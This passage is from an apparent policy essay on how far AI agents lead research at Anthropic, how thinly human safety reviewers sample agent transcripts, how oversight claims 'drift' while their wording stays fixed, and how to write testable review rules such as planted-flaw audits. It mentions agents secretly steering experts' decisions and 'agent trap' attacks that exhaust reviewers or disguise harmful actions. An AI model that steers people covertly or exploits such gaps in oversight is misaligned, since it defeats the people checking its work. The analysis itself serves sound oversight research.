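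In August, Claude led 26% of the work, and over 90% was at "collaborates" or above. Anthropic found no measured part of its research at level 5. Between 64% and 74% of the work was therefore at "collaborates", where people still make the decisions. This fits the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November. It describes AI systems proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

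The obvious weakness is that Claude models rated Claude's work. Even if the second model was independent of the first, Anthropic made both, so they could easily make the same mistakes. It is unclear whether Anthropic would prefer a high or a low figure, since a high one may impress investors and alarm governments. A rater that works from records also has trouble telling level 4 from level 5, because a record that someone approved an experiment rarely shows whether that person thought about it.

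The share also depends on how finely the company divides its tasks. Suppose a company has 100 equally weighted task categories and AI leads 26 of them. If the company splits ten of those 26 into two categories each, AI leads 36 out of 110, or 33%, though nobody's work has changed. Epoch AI acknowledges that others could reasonably choose a different level of detail.

These problems affect the comparison with February less. A rater that is always a little too generous will get both months wrong in the same direction, and a small bias can't explain a rise of 25 percentage points. But the comparison is only valid if both months use the same list of tasks and the same rating standard. It may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to that level.

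METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This does not measure the share of work that Claude leads, but it makes a large change during 2026 more believable.

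Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor its automation figures among other things. This would be an improvement if the evaluators could publish any disagreements.

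### How other people describe level 4

Some descriptions of Anthropic's 26% figure have loosened its definition. In Epoch AI's rubric, the person makes a high-level request and then supervises, corrects and approves. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the 26% as work that AI systems complete "with only high-level supervision", which applies "high-level" to the supervision instead of the request. A researcher who asks for "a faster way to train this model" and then checks every experiment has made a high-level request, but most people wouldn't call such close checking high-level supervision.

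凤凰网 compares the levels to those for self-driving cars and says that the human only supervises at level 4. In Epoch AI's scale, the human at that level also corrects and approves. The comparison is misleading here because the passenger in an SAE level 4 car has none of these tasks, though it is a natural one to make, since both scales run from 0 to 5.

Neither description is a serious error in a short summary. But a legislator who read only the summaries could conclude that Anthropic had relaxed its supervision of a quarter of its research, even though the figure doesn't measure how closely anyone supervises that work.

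### Two groups of overseers

The person in the definition of level 4 is usually the researcher who gave the agent its task. Anthropic also has safety reviewers, who look for harmful behaviour by agents that other people are using. Each week they read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that automatic monitors flag, or 0.05%.

According to Anthropic, the monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues use this rate to estimate how much the agents produce. If the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are 0.2% of the total, the agents produce 50 million a week, and if they are 0.1%, 100 million.

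| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50–100 million | 100% |
| AI monitors flag | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Safety reviewers read | About 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

The safety reviewers therefore read between one in a million and one in two million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's disclosures that it escalates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions for review. That share is at least ten times larger than Anthropic's, but the companies may define sessions, transcripts and reviews differently.

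Reviewing 50 transcripts may be enough if the filter picks the right ones, so the tiny share alone doesn't show that review is inadequate. People also probably see more of what the agents do than the share suggests. Pistillo and colleagues come close to suggesting otherwise in their summary, where they write that human personnel review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, but they make clear in the body of their paper that this refers to dedicated safety review. Researchers at level 4 also approve outputs, and those at level 3 make many of the decisions themselves. Most of Anthropic's AI research is at one of these two levels, so somebody presumably looks at most of the results, if not at the transcripts.

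It is much less certain how carefully employees check agents' work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive agents worked six hours that month for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many employees now build tools to keep track of agents instead, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

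Wilmers and colleagues also found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. This is good evidence that people still control when much of the work continues. The waiting also gives the company a strong reason to want faster responses from people, or to let the agents continue without them.

### How well either group does its job

The 26% and the count of 50 transcripts don't measure how many problems people catch. Anthropic has said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human safety review, or of the AI-written summaries that precede it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at either company, and propose planting flaws to see how many the reviewers miss.

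The public evidence about researchers who supervise their own agents is also thin and not very reassuring. Anthropic warned in its February report on Claude Opus 4.6 that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand". Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin studied how agents affect experts' research decisions. In their trial, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly favouring 86% of the time. This is less worrying if they would often have chosen that option anyway. But a person who takes the agent's advice that often is approving the output, so the work would still be at level 4.

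Anthropic's second measure, on oversight, includes a system that checks agents' actions before they happen. According to 凤凰网, it reviewed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Like an approval rate, this is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the decisions should have been blocked. It also describes only what the software did, so it doesn't add to what is known about the people.

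As with the scales for single agents, a regulator would have to ask for the catch rate separately.

### What an average can hide

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research raise a different objection, that a company-wide share doesn't show how the AI-led tasks are distributed. People may be involved in most of a company's research even though AI already leads every task in one line of it.

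Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each with ten tasks of equal weight, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks.

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Lines where AI leads all ten tasks | 0 | 2 |
| AI-led tasks in the other lines | 2 or 3 in each | 6 in total |
| Company-wide share | 26% | 26% |

In the first case, people do or closely direct most of the work in every line. In the second, AI systems run two whole lines, from choosing experiments to writing up the results, while people only supervise, correct and approve. If one of those two lines were improving the next model's training, faulty or dangerous choices could compound in it long before the company-wide figure looked alarming.

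This is a good argument, and some evidence suggests that such projects already exist. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment. Anthropic called setting the direction "the only meaningful role a human played". One project doesn't show that any line of research at Anthropic now works this way from end to end.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report a level for each category of task on a standard list, and to flag every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks. They propose that a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, write the reporting standard. Companies could report in public or confidentially to the government. The confidential option matters because Anthropic would probably redact a detailed list of the research tasks that Claude can lead from a public report.

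A company could avoid the yes-or-no flag by keeping one small task in each line at level 3, such as assembling the final report, or by defining each line to include something people still do. Reporting the share of AI-led tasks in each line would be harder to get around.

Pistillo and colleagues also call these lines "closed" loops, which is a stronger claim than the levels support. If every task is at level 4, a person still approves every output, so the loop is effectively closed only if those approvals rarely change anything. This may well be true in some places, but finding out requires testing the approvers, because neither an average nor a task-by-task list of levels would show it.

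Task-level reporting also needs to cover the right tasks. Epoch AI's list includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, it omits safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could hand that decision to an agent without changing any of its ratings on the list. OpenAI's reporting has the opposite gap from Anthropic's, because OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates for each category of task but no automation levels.

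### RAND, California and the use of levels in policy

Two recent policy reports also use autonomy levels. One is *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published in October 2026 by Gopal Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the report treats a research agent's autonomy level as one factor in how much oversight the agent needs.

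The phrase "one of" matters because an agent that speeds up code on AI chips and an agent that designs new model architectures could both be at level 4, but a bad decision by the second could affect how its successors behave. Pistillo and colleagues therefore pair the level with a measure of what agents can do without approval, such as how much computing power they can assign to experiments and whether they can access training runs. This is the distinction between autonomy and reach that Safin and Balta drew for ordinary agents, applied to research.

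*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* is a report to California's governor from the state's Government Operations Agency, dated 16 November. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it recommends requiring companies to report automation levels much as Anthropic has done voluntarily. Companies would have no such duty until legislators acted on the recommendation. Legislators would also have to choose a list of tasks, decide how to weight them and say who assigns the levels. If each company settled these questions for itself, one could report 26% and another 40% for the same amount of automation.

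A duty to report automation levels would be useful even though it wouldn't require anyone to supervise an agent. Governments learn about automation inside AI companies mainly from what the companies choose to publish. A reported rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is worth knowing about, even if the true rise was from 3% to 20%.

The same levels would be much less useful as an oversight rule. If a law forbade any AI research at level 5, an investigator could find a breach when an agent's output went into the next model without a recorded approval. But a company could comply by having somebody click "approve", so the rule would be little stronger than a requirement for a human in the loop.

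Automation levels would be better used to trigger a test. When a category of research moves from level 3 to level 4, people stop making many of the smaller decisions and start judging finished work. This is a good time to require the company to test whether those people can judge the work, and to report the result. A separate rule would set the standard for passing.

Even as a measure of change, the scale may not stay useful for long. The share at "collaborates" or above is already over 90%, so it has little room to rise. If the share at "leads" kept growing by 25 points every six months, it would reach 100% in about 18 months, in early 2028, though progress could easily be slower or faster. Once most work is at level 4, the scale will show only movement from level 4 to level 5, and that boundary depends on how much the person approving the work is really involved.

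## How an oversight claim can weaken while its wording stays the same

Suppose the company's policy states that a human approves every release its coding agent makes. A year later, the company still follows this policy, but the agent releases ten times as often and the release engineer spends a tenth as long on each release. The company's customers now have less protection, even though the policy's wording hasn't changed.

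Drift is a change in what an oversight claim guarantees while its wording stays the same. It differs from a breach because the company still does what the policy says. It also differs from a rewrite, such as the Pentagon's 2023 weapons directive, which anyone can compare with the 2012 edition. People can detect drift only from records of what people and machines did. The table lists five ways drift can happen, each with an invented line of policy as an example.

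| Route | What changes | What stays the same on paper | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase covers several roles | The person stops approving actions and starts watching them, or rating them later | "A human is in the loop" | The time of each action and of the person's response to it |
| Actions multiply but reviewers don't | Each action gets less of a reviewer's time | "A human approves every release" | Releases per week and the hours spent reviewing them |
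| AI takes over review | People see only what a model passes on | "All actions are subject to human oversight" | Who or what decided each case, and a human check of cases the model cleared |
| The company classifies its own system | The system gains abilities but keeps its old class | "High-risk agents need two approvers" | Dated classifications with reasons, and a log of changes to the system |
| The threshold lies beyond any existing system | Agents gain power without reaching the threshold | "Fully autonomous agents need board approval" | A count of the systems the rule has ever covered |

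### Three origins of "human in the loop"

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields in which the human had different roles. In aviation, the person had to prevent unintended harm by an automated system. In debates about autonomous weapons, the person had to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the person supplied responses that developers could use to train the model further.

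Under Baum and Laux's definitions, only the person who authorises a weapon's actions is clearly in the loop. A pilot who watches an autopilot is on the loop. Someone who labels a model's outputs may have no power over any particular action, because the labelling can happen weeks after it. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore covers all three positions that Human Rights Watch separated in 2012 (in, on and out of the loop).

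An agent's user can do all three jobs with one click. When a developer approves the coding agent's release, the click authorises it, gives the developer a chance to stop a bad one, and may become training data for the next model. If the company instead lets the agent release on its own and asks developers to rate the week's releases on Friday, it has dropped the authorisation and kept the feedback. It could still correctly advertise a human in the loop, in the machine-learning sense. The timestamps would show the change, because the developer's input would now come after the release instead of before it.

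A claim that an agent requires approval can weaken in a similar way. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which by default needs approval to edit files and run commands. Approval to edit lasts for one session, but approval to run a command is permanent for that project or command. A command that "requires approval" may therefore run because somebody approved it months earlier. Tencent limits the risk by having CodeBuddy ask again when a command looks suspicious, for example when a familiar download command includes an extra instruction that writes a file.

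Role names can also lose content between documents. IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' user roles into four levels of human involvement. At the highest level of autonomy, the human "observes", and IMDA mentions only that someone may audit the agent's actions afterwards, whereas Feng and colleagues' observer had an emergency off switch. IMDA asks elsewhere for a way to take agents offline, but a company that copied only the list of levels would miss it.

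### Ten times the releases

Suppose the release engineer spends 20 minutes reviewing each of ten releases a day, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. At 100 releases a day, reviews of that length would take more than 33 hours. If the engineer's total reviewing time stays the same, each release gets two minutes.

Suppose also that one release in 50 is faulty, and that the engineer catches 90% of faults in a 20-minute review but only 40% in a two-minute review. At ten releases a day, with 20 minutes for each, the engineer misses a faulty release about once in 50 working days. At 100 a day, with two minutes for each, the engineer misses about six a week.

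Even an engineer who still caught 90% of faults would let one through every week, because there are ten times as many faults. A required catch rate would therefore reveal hurried reviewing but not the growth in volume. To detect both, the company also has to count the faults that reach customers.

Anthropic's safety reviewers read about 50 transcripts a week. If the number of transcripts doubled and the reviewers still read 50, they would read half as large a share, but a description of the process would still be accurate.

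### When models do the reviewing

IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. In the *Singapore Consensus* companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) go a little further, calling it impossible for people to approve each action as agents take on longer tasks. Their human oversight principle accepts approval before an action, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. In batch review, a person looks at many actions together, possibly after the agent has taken them. Approval requirements can relax if an agent proves reliable.

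There are good reasons to send fewer decisions to human reviewers. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft wants reviewers to see only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a weakness. Google DeepMind's work on "agent traps" describes possible attacks that deliberately wear reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary of something harmful. Someone who reads 20 well-chosen plans may well catch more problems than someone who clicks through 2,000 prompts.

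But the principle also covers very different arrangements. A company could start by having a person approve every payment and, over two years, move to having a model check the payments and a person read the model's weekly summary. It could cite the same principle throughout.

Bengio and colleagues recognize part of this danger. In the main report, they warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. They call for research on verifying it. The companion report accepts this practice, although the main report treats it as an unsolved research problem.

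A log can record whether a person or a model made each decision, but not whether the model was right to clear the cases that no person reviewed. To find that out, people have to check a random sample of those cases. Suppose a company's model clears 10,000 actions a week, and a reviewer who never misses a fault finds none in a random 300. The company can then be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. That still allows for up to 100 bad actions a week, which may be acceptable for spelling corrections but not for payments.

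Relaxing approvals for a reliable agent can also go wrong if the evidence of its reliability is that reviewers rarely objected. Tired reviewers would make the agent look reliable, and the company would then review it even less. Faults that customers report or colleagues plant are better evidence because they don't depend on the reviewers' verdicts.

According to IMDA, employees at Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, vet outsiders' messages before the company's public-facing agent receives them. The company expects this vetting to become unnecessary as the agent gets safer and more reliable. That is a reasonable plan, but the company should decide beforehand how much safer the agent has to be.

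### Self-classification and distant thresholds

A company that classifies its own system can keep the same class while the system changes, and it may have a reason to, as Tesla had when it called its driving system Level 2. Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act gives some companies a similar choice. A provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) can conclude that a system in a listed high-risk area is not high-risk, and the human oversight duties in Article 14 then don't apply.

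The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened the record that would expose a bad classification. Providers that use this exemption must still register their systems in an EU database, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) points out that they now have to upload less information. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed the amendments altogether, but its complaint on this point is fair. Suppose a provider registers a tool that only reformats job applications, then adds a feature that ranks the applicants. An outsider could spot the mismatch from a dated entry with a full explanation, but perhaps not from a short one.

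The amendments also allow drift in older systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems that reach the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a modification. An agent's model, tools and instructions can all change within a month, and the provider will usually be the first to judge whether those changes together amount to a substantial modification.

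An oversight rule can also have little effect because its threshold is set beyond any system in use. Britain's old definition of an autonomous weapon and China's five criteria described machines that armies didn't have or didn't want. The coding agent's company could do the same by requiring board approval for "fully autonomous agents" and defining them as agents that choose their own goals and that nobody can stop. The agent could then be given the power to release software, delete accounts and spend money, and the board might never hear about the change.

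Strictly speaking, such a rule can't weaken because it never guaranteed anything, but the risk it leaves uncovered grows as the agent becomes able to do more. When the agent could only correct spelling, the lack of a guarantee did little harm.

A rule that has never applied to anything may still be a good one, since a ban may work by deterring people. But whoever writes it should be able to describe a system it would apply to that somebody might plausibly build.

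### What three current texts fix

Article 14 is not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus delayed its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the article's wording, so a company that quoted Article 14 in its brochures could keep quoting it, even though the duties for listed uses would now start 16 months later.

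The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". EU law therefore makes a system's autonomy a factor in how much oversight it needs, but Article 14 gives no scale for measuring it. A provider could pick Feng and colleagues' levels, which put the nightly error-report agent at the top, or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which put it near the bottom. The article also covers only high-risk systems, so the coding agent probably falls outside it unless the company uses it for something like screening job applicants.

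The table compares the article with the two Singapore texts on the six items of an oversight requirement.

| Item | Article 14 | IMDA's framework, May 2026 | *Singapore Consensus* companion report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | People assigned to the job, and two of them for certain biometric identifications | People with the expertise to judge the agent's actions | Not specified, though whoever runs a chain of agents must keep its oversight coherent |
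| Which actions | No general list | High-stakes, irreversible and atypical ones, and any that users add | Depends on risk, reversibility and sensitivity |
| Information | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | A short request that makes the risk clear | Plan summaries and records of tool use |
| Power | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Approve, reject or edit | Pause, redirect, stop or reverse |
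| Speed | Nothing | No deadline, but very quick reviews count as a warning sign | No deadline for reviewers |
| Reliability | "Effectively", with no figure | Audits of override rates and response times, with no target | Evidence of the agent's reliability, but no standard for the reviewers |

Article 14 is strongest on power and information. It has no general list of actions, so a provider could satisfy much of it with a well-designed stop button and a good manual.

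IMDA's framework specifies the most, and its list of actions is concrete enough to argue about. It handles slow reviewers sensibly by suggesting that the system refuse an action when no supervisor is reachable, so a missing reviewer delays the company's work but doesn't let a bad action through. IMDA also warns that people may be rubber-stamping if they seldom reject or change what the agent proposes. However, a low override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate.

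The oversight claim in the companion report can weaken most easily in this way. The report calls for data on how well the agent performs before approvals are relaxed, but it sets no standard for how well the people who give those approvals perform, even though it describes at length how they tire.

### Green's survey of government policies

Governments have required human oversight of simpler algorithms for years. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned risk scores in American criminal justice and a tool for screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green sorted the documents into three groups by their central principle of oversight.

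Twenty policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to understand the algorithm, disagree with it, and avoid depending on it.

Many countries borrowed the word "solely" from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but their laws give people different guarantees. Laws in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default. Those in Brazil, Bahrain and Uganda allow them but give people certain protections. Twelve of the policies include a right to human review after the decision, which helps only people who know about the right and have time to use it.

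Green concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Green also concludes that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and a front-line employee to blame when the algorithms fail.

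The first conclusion has reasonable support, but with exceptions. Green cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence also concerns people judging single predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which is a different task from reviewing an agent's plan. Green chose ten of the 41 documents because the tools were controversial, so the sample isn't random. The second conclusion depends on what agencies would have done without the policies, which a survey of documents can't establish.

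### The defence of vague terms

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as "two engineers must sign every release", settles most cases in advance, while a standard, such as "effective oversight", leaves someone to judge each case. Rules make decisions more predictable, but standards can adapt to unforeseen circumstances. Green accepts that "meaningful" could be a legitimate standard whose content depends on context, as long as some of that content improves decisions.

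Drift can also strengthen protection. Article 22 of the GDPR has kept its 2016 wording but now guarantees more, because regulators and a court have interpreted its vague language more specifically. The article covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so read literally, it would exclude a decision that a person approved without reading. EU data protection authorities issued guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the UK regulator added that rubber-stamping doesn't take a decision outside the article. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

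Courts can also adopt a weak meaning of oversight. The supreme courts of Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016 allowed risk scores in sentencing, partly because judges could still decide how much weight to give them. Green's evidence suggests that this discretion is a poor safeguard.

Precise rules date quickly. In January 2026, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* referred to version 2.0 of OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to accounts, and by May it referred to version 2.1. A law that named version 2.0 in January would have looked old by May, while one that required "strong authentication" would not. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve every command protects people when an agent runs ten commands a day, but mostly tires the approver when it runs a thousand.

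Standards gain content only when somebody writes guidance, inspectors can demand records, auditors test what companies tell them, and courts hear cases. The EU has some of this. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect them remotely or on site. These systems could include many leading agents.

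The rest is incomplete. When the European Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it acknowledged that countries were late to designate authorities and assessment bodies, and that technical standards and guidance were missing. The deadline for setting up the national authorities that supervise the market passed on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

The technical standards matter most, because companies that follow them will be presumed to comply. The standards could define "effectively" as something a company has to test, or reduce it to a checklist that any system with a stop button would pass. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the new deadlines apply whether or not the standards are ready. Courts will have little chance to interpret Article 14 before December 2027, because no company can breach it until then.

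Singapore's IMDA actively develops guidance, but compliance with its framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law notes. Organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do. More than 60 companies commented on the first version, so the guidance is quickly becoming more detailed, but much of its account of current practice comes from companies describing their own products.

The defence of vague terms is therefore persuasive where regulators and courts have had years to interpret them, as with the GDPR. But for AI agents, each company currently decides what "effective" or "meaningful" requires, so it can lower the standard when review becomes expensive.

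Green proposes that before government agencies use an algorithm, they justify it in writing, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval. This would be slow, and a private company couldn't easily copy the public approval step. But the evidence would provide a baseline for later comparison, which most of the policies he surveyed lack.

### Would anyone notice?

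A good study of drift would choose policies whose wording had stayed the same, measure what reviewers did at two dates, and ask customers, employees and regulators what they thought the policies guaranteed. Comparing successive versions of a policy finds rewrites but misses drift, because the versions may be identical.

These examples are single cases, and they don't all point the same way. IMDA's guidance became more specific. In January, IMDA told organisations to audit human oversight regularly but didn't explain how. By May, it had added override rates, response times and a search for reviewers whose decisions look unusual. In Britain, seven years passed between the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomy and the Lords committee's objection to it. Anthropic announced the change to Claude Code's default mode, so any customer could have known about it, but the announcement doesn't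 show how many customers rechecked their policies.

These changes are available as examples only because someone noticed them, so they can't show how often drift goes unnoticed.

Green's survey gives an indirect reason to worry, because he found that policymakers who call for human oversight rarely cite evidence that it works, and that the research they do cite is usually about its limits. An organisation that never measured its reviewers' performance can't tell whether it has got worse. The coding agent's company could see that its approvals had dropped from 20 minutes to two only if it had kept records of review times since they took 20.

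## Writing oversight requirements that can be tested

A testable policy has to state what reviewers must be able to do and how the company will check that they can. For example, "A human approves every release" is not testable because it leaves out both.

### What the engineer and the agent need from each other

Johnson and Bradshaw, two critics of levels, worked with colleagues on *Coactive Design* (2014), which starts from how a person and a machine depend on each other in a shared task instead of from levels. It derives three design requirements from that dependence. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means each acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

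Designers use a table to break the task into steps, list the abilities each step needs, and rate how well the person or the machine could do the step alone. They also assess whether the other could help by making the step possible, more reliable or faster. The requirements depend on which kinds of help the designers decide to support. In one example, a robot can avoid obstacles but can't always determine whether it could drive through one. For a person to help, they have to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask them before it proceeds, and their answer has to change its route.

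For the coding agent's releases, the exercise might produce this:

| | What the engineer needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The changed lines, the test results and a list of tests that didn't run | Whether a reviewer is available, and the reason for any refusal |
| Predict | It always stops before a release, and never alters the code after approval | Which changes need approval, and how long an answer usually takes |
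| Direct | Refusing, amending or withdrawing a release | A way to flag a risk or request a second reviewer |

The ban on altering code after approval is easy to overlook, and nothing in a label such as "level 5" shows that it is needed. Without the ban, customers could receive a different version from the one the engineer approved.

Johnson and colleagues used their method in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which 26 teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. They first automated part of one task by recording the robot as it grasped and lifted a hose, then replaying the recording. This kept failing because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator could no longer check it either. Showing the operator each step in advance didn't help enough, since any failure still meant starting again. The approach worked once the operator could also change,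 repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the task, 8 of 50 recorded sequences failed, and the team recovered each time.

The operator gave 99% of arm commands in those runs through one convenient control, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without a clumsier control used for the other 1%. A company should therefore hesitate to remove a stop or withdraw button just because people rarely use it.

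The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. One win doesn't show that the method caused it, and Johnson and colleagues were judging their own work. Their operator could also usually see when the robot had failed, whereas a faulty release can look like a good one. Coactive design helps a company work out what its release engineer needs, but it doesn't set a standard for how well the engineer must perform.

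### Whether the reviewer can and will act

Sterz and colleagues add two conditions for effective oversight to the epistemic access and causal power described earlier. The first is self-control, the ability to decide on any course of action open to you and follow through. Someone too exhausted or bored to pay attention lacks it. The second is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Epistemic access, causal power and self-control together also make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

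A company that wants someone to blame can name a developer in its policy, but a developer who has a minute to approve a one-sentence plan probably lacks the access needed to be responsible for the result. People in a similar position seem to feel this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The finding is about how people felt, not how many crashes they would have prevented, but someone who feels unconnected to the outcome has less reason to check carefully.

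An auditor can't observe a reviewer's intentions but can check what the reviewer stands to gain. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has little direct equivalent of a condition on intentions. They describe a manager who has to hire the best candidates while watching for unfair treatment by the hiring system. A release engineer whose bonus depends on shipping by Friday has a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making oversight work stimulating and giving reviewers autonomy, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing it badly. The company can at least choose a reviewer without such a conflict.

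Holding reviewers accountable can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who have to file a report whenever they overrule the system may let a bad output through because they can't think of a good explanation for refusing it. The company should therefore make refusing a release no more work than approving it.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much access or power is enough, because the answer differs between settings. That is reasonable in a general definition, but a company writing a rule for one agent has to specify how much.

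### Which actions need a person

A rule can require approval based on an action's consequences instead of the agent's level. Zheng and colleagues, who distinguish an agent's capabilities from its permissions, treat a coding agent's change to a source-code archive as reversible because the archive keeps the old version, but they don't consider commands to an industrial chemical process reversible. Some companies automatically release any change that reaches the archive, so whether a code change is reversible also depends on the setting.

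The rule has to be based on an action's stakes as well as its reversibility. Nobody can unsend a message to a colleague, but few companies would want an engineer to approve every one.

| The coding agent's action | If it goes wrong | Undoing it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a separate copy of the code | Some wasted work | One command | No approval |
| Messaging a colleague | Confusion | Impossible | No approval, but a daily limit |
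| Releasing software | Faults reach every customer | Possible, but customers may already have lost data | Approval |
| Changing who can log in | Outsiders get in | Easy for the setting, impossible for stolen data | Approval |
| Deleting customer accounts | Customers lose their records | Depends on the backups | Approval, after a check that the backup works |

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents in cybersecurity. In one example, an agent removes phishing emails. It can safely read every mailbox, but a wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message, so Zeltser sets its autonomy separately for reading and deleting. Each workflow gets a row in a table, which also records who is accountable for the agent's actions, where a person can approve or reverse them, what harm remains possible, and what would cause the decision to be reconsidered.

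The list of actions also determines how many reviewers the company needs. Suppose it runs 40 coding agents, each makes ten approval requests a day, and a proper review takes six minutes:

40 × 10 × 6 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 reviewer-hours a day.

If an engineer can review carefully for four hours a day, the company needs ten engineers. A single engineer would have 36 seconds to review each request.

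Restricting approval to the actions that need it greatly reduces the review work. If only two in ten requests concern releases, logins or deletions, 80 still need approval, which would take eight hours at six minutes each. But these are the harder cases, and at 15 minutes each they would take 20 hours and require five engineers. Requests may also arrive together. If half of them come in at four o'clock, five engineers need two hours to clear the queue, so the company has to decide in advance whether the agents will wait.

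### Planting errors

Reviewers who have enough time can still miss faults. Pistillo and colleagues propose several measures that would show whether reviewers catch them. They wrote these measures for AI companies' reports to government, but most would also suit an ordinary company.

The main measure is the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the people. Apollo Research has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors by planting failures in real agents' transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues want the test to concentrate on the human reviewers, because they are the last check on whatever the monitors miss. A single combined figure could also hide weak reviewing. Suppose the coding agent's company plants 100 flaws. An automatic check catches 80, and the engineers catch 5 of the 20 it misses. Only 15% escape, even though the engineers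 caught just a quarter of the flaws that reached them. If the automatic check broke down, they might not catch many more.

American regulators already require such tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether airport screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

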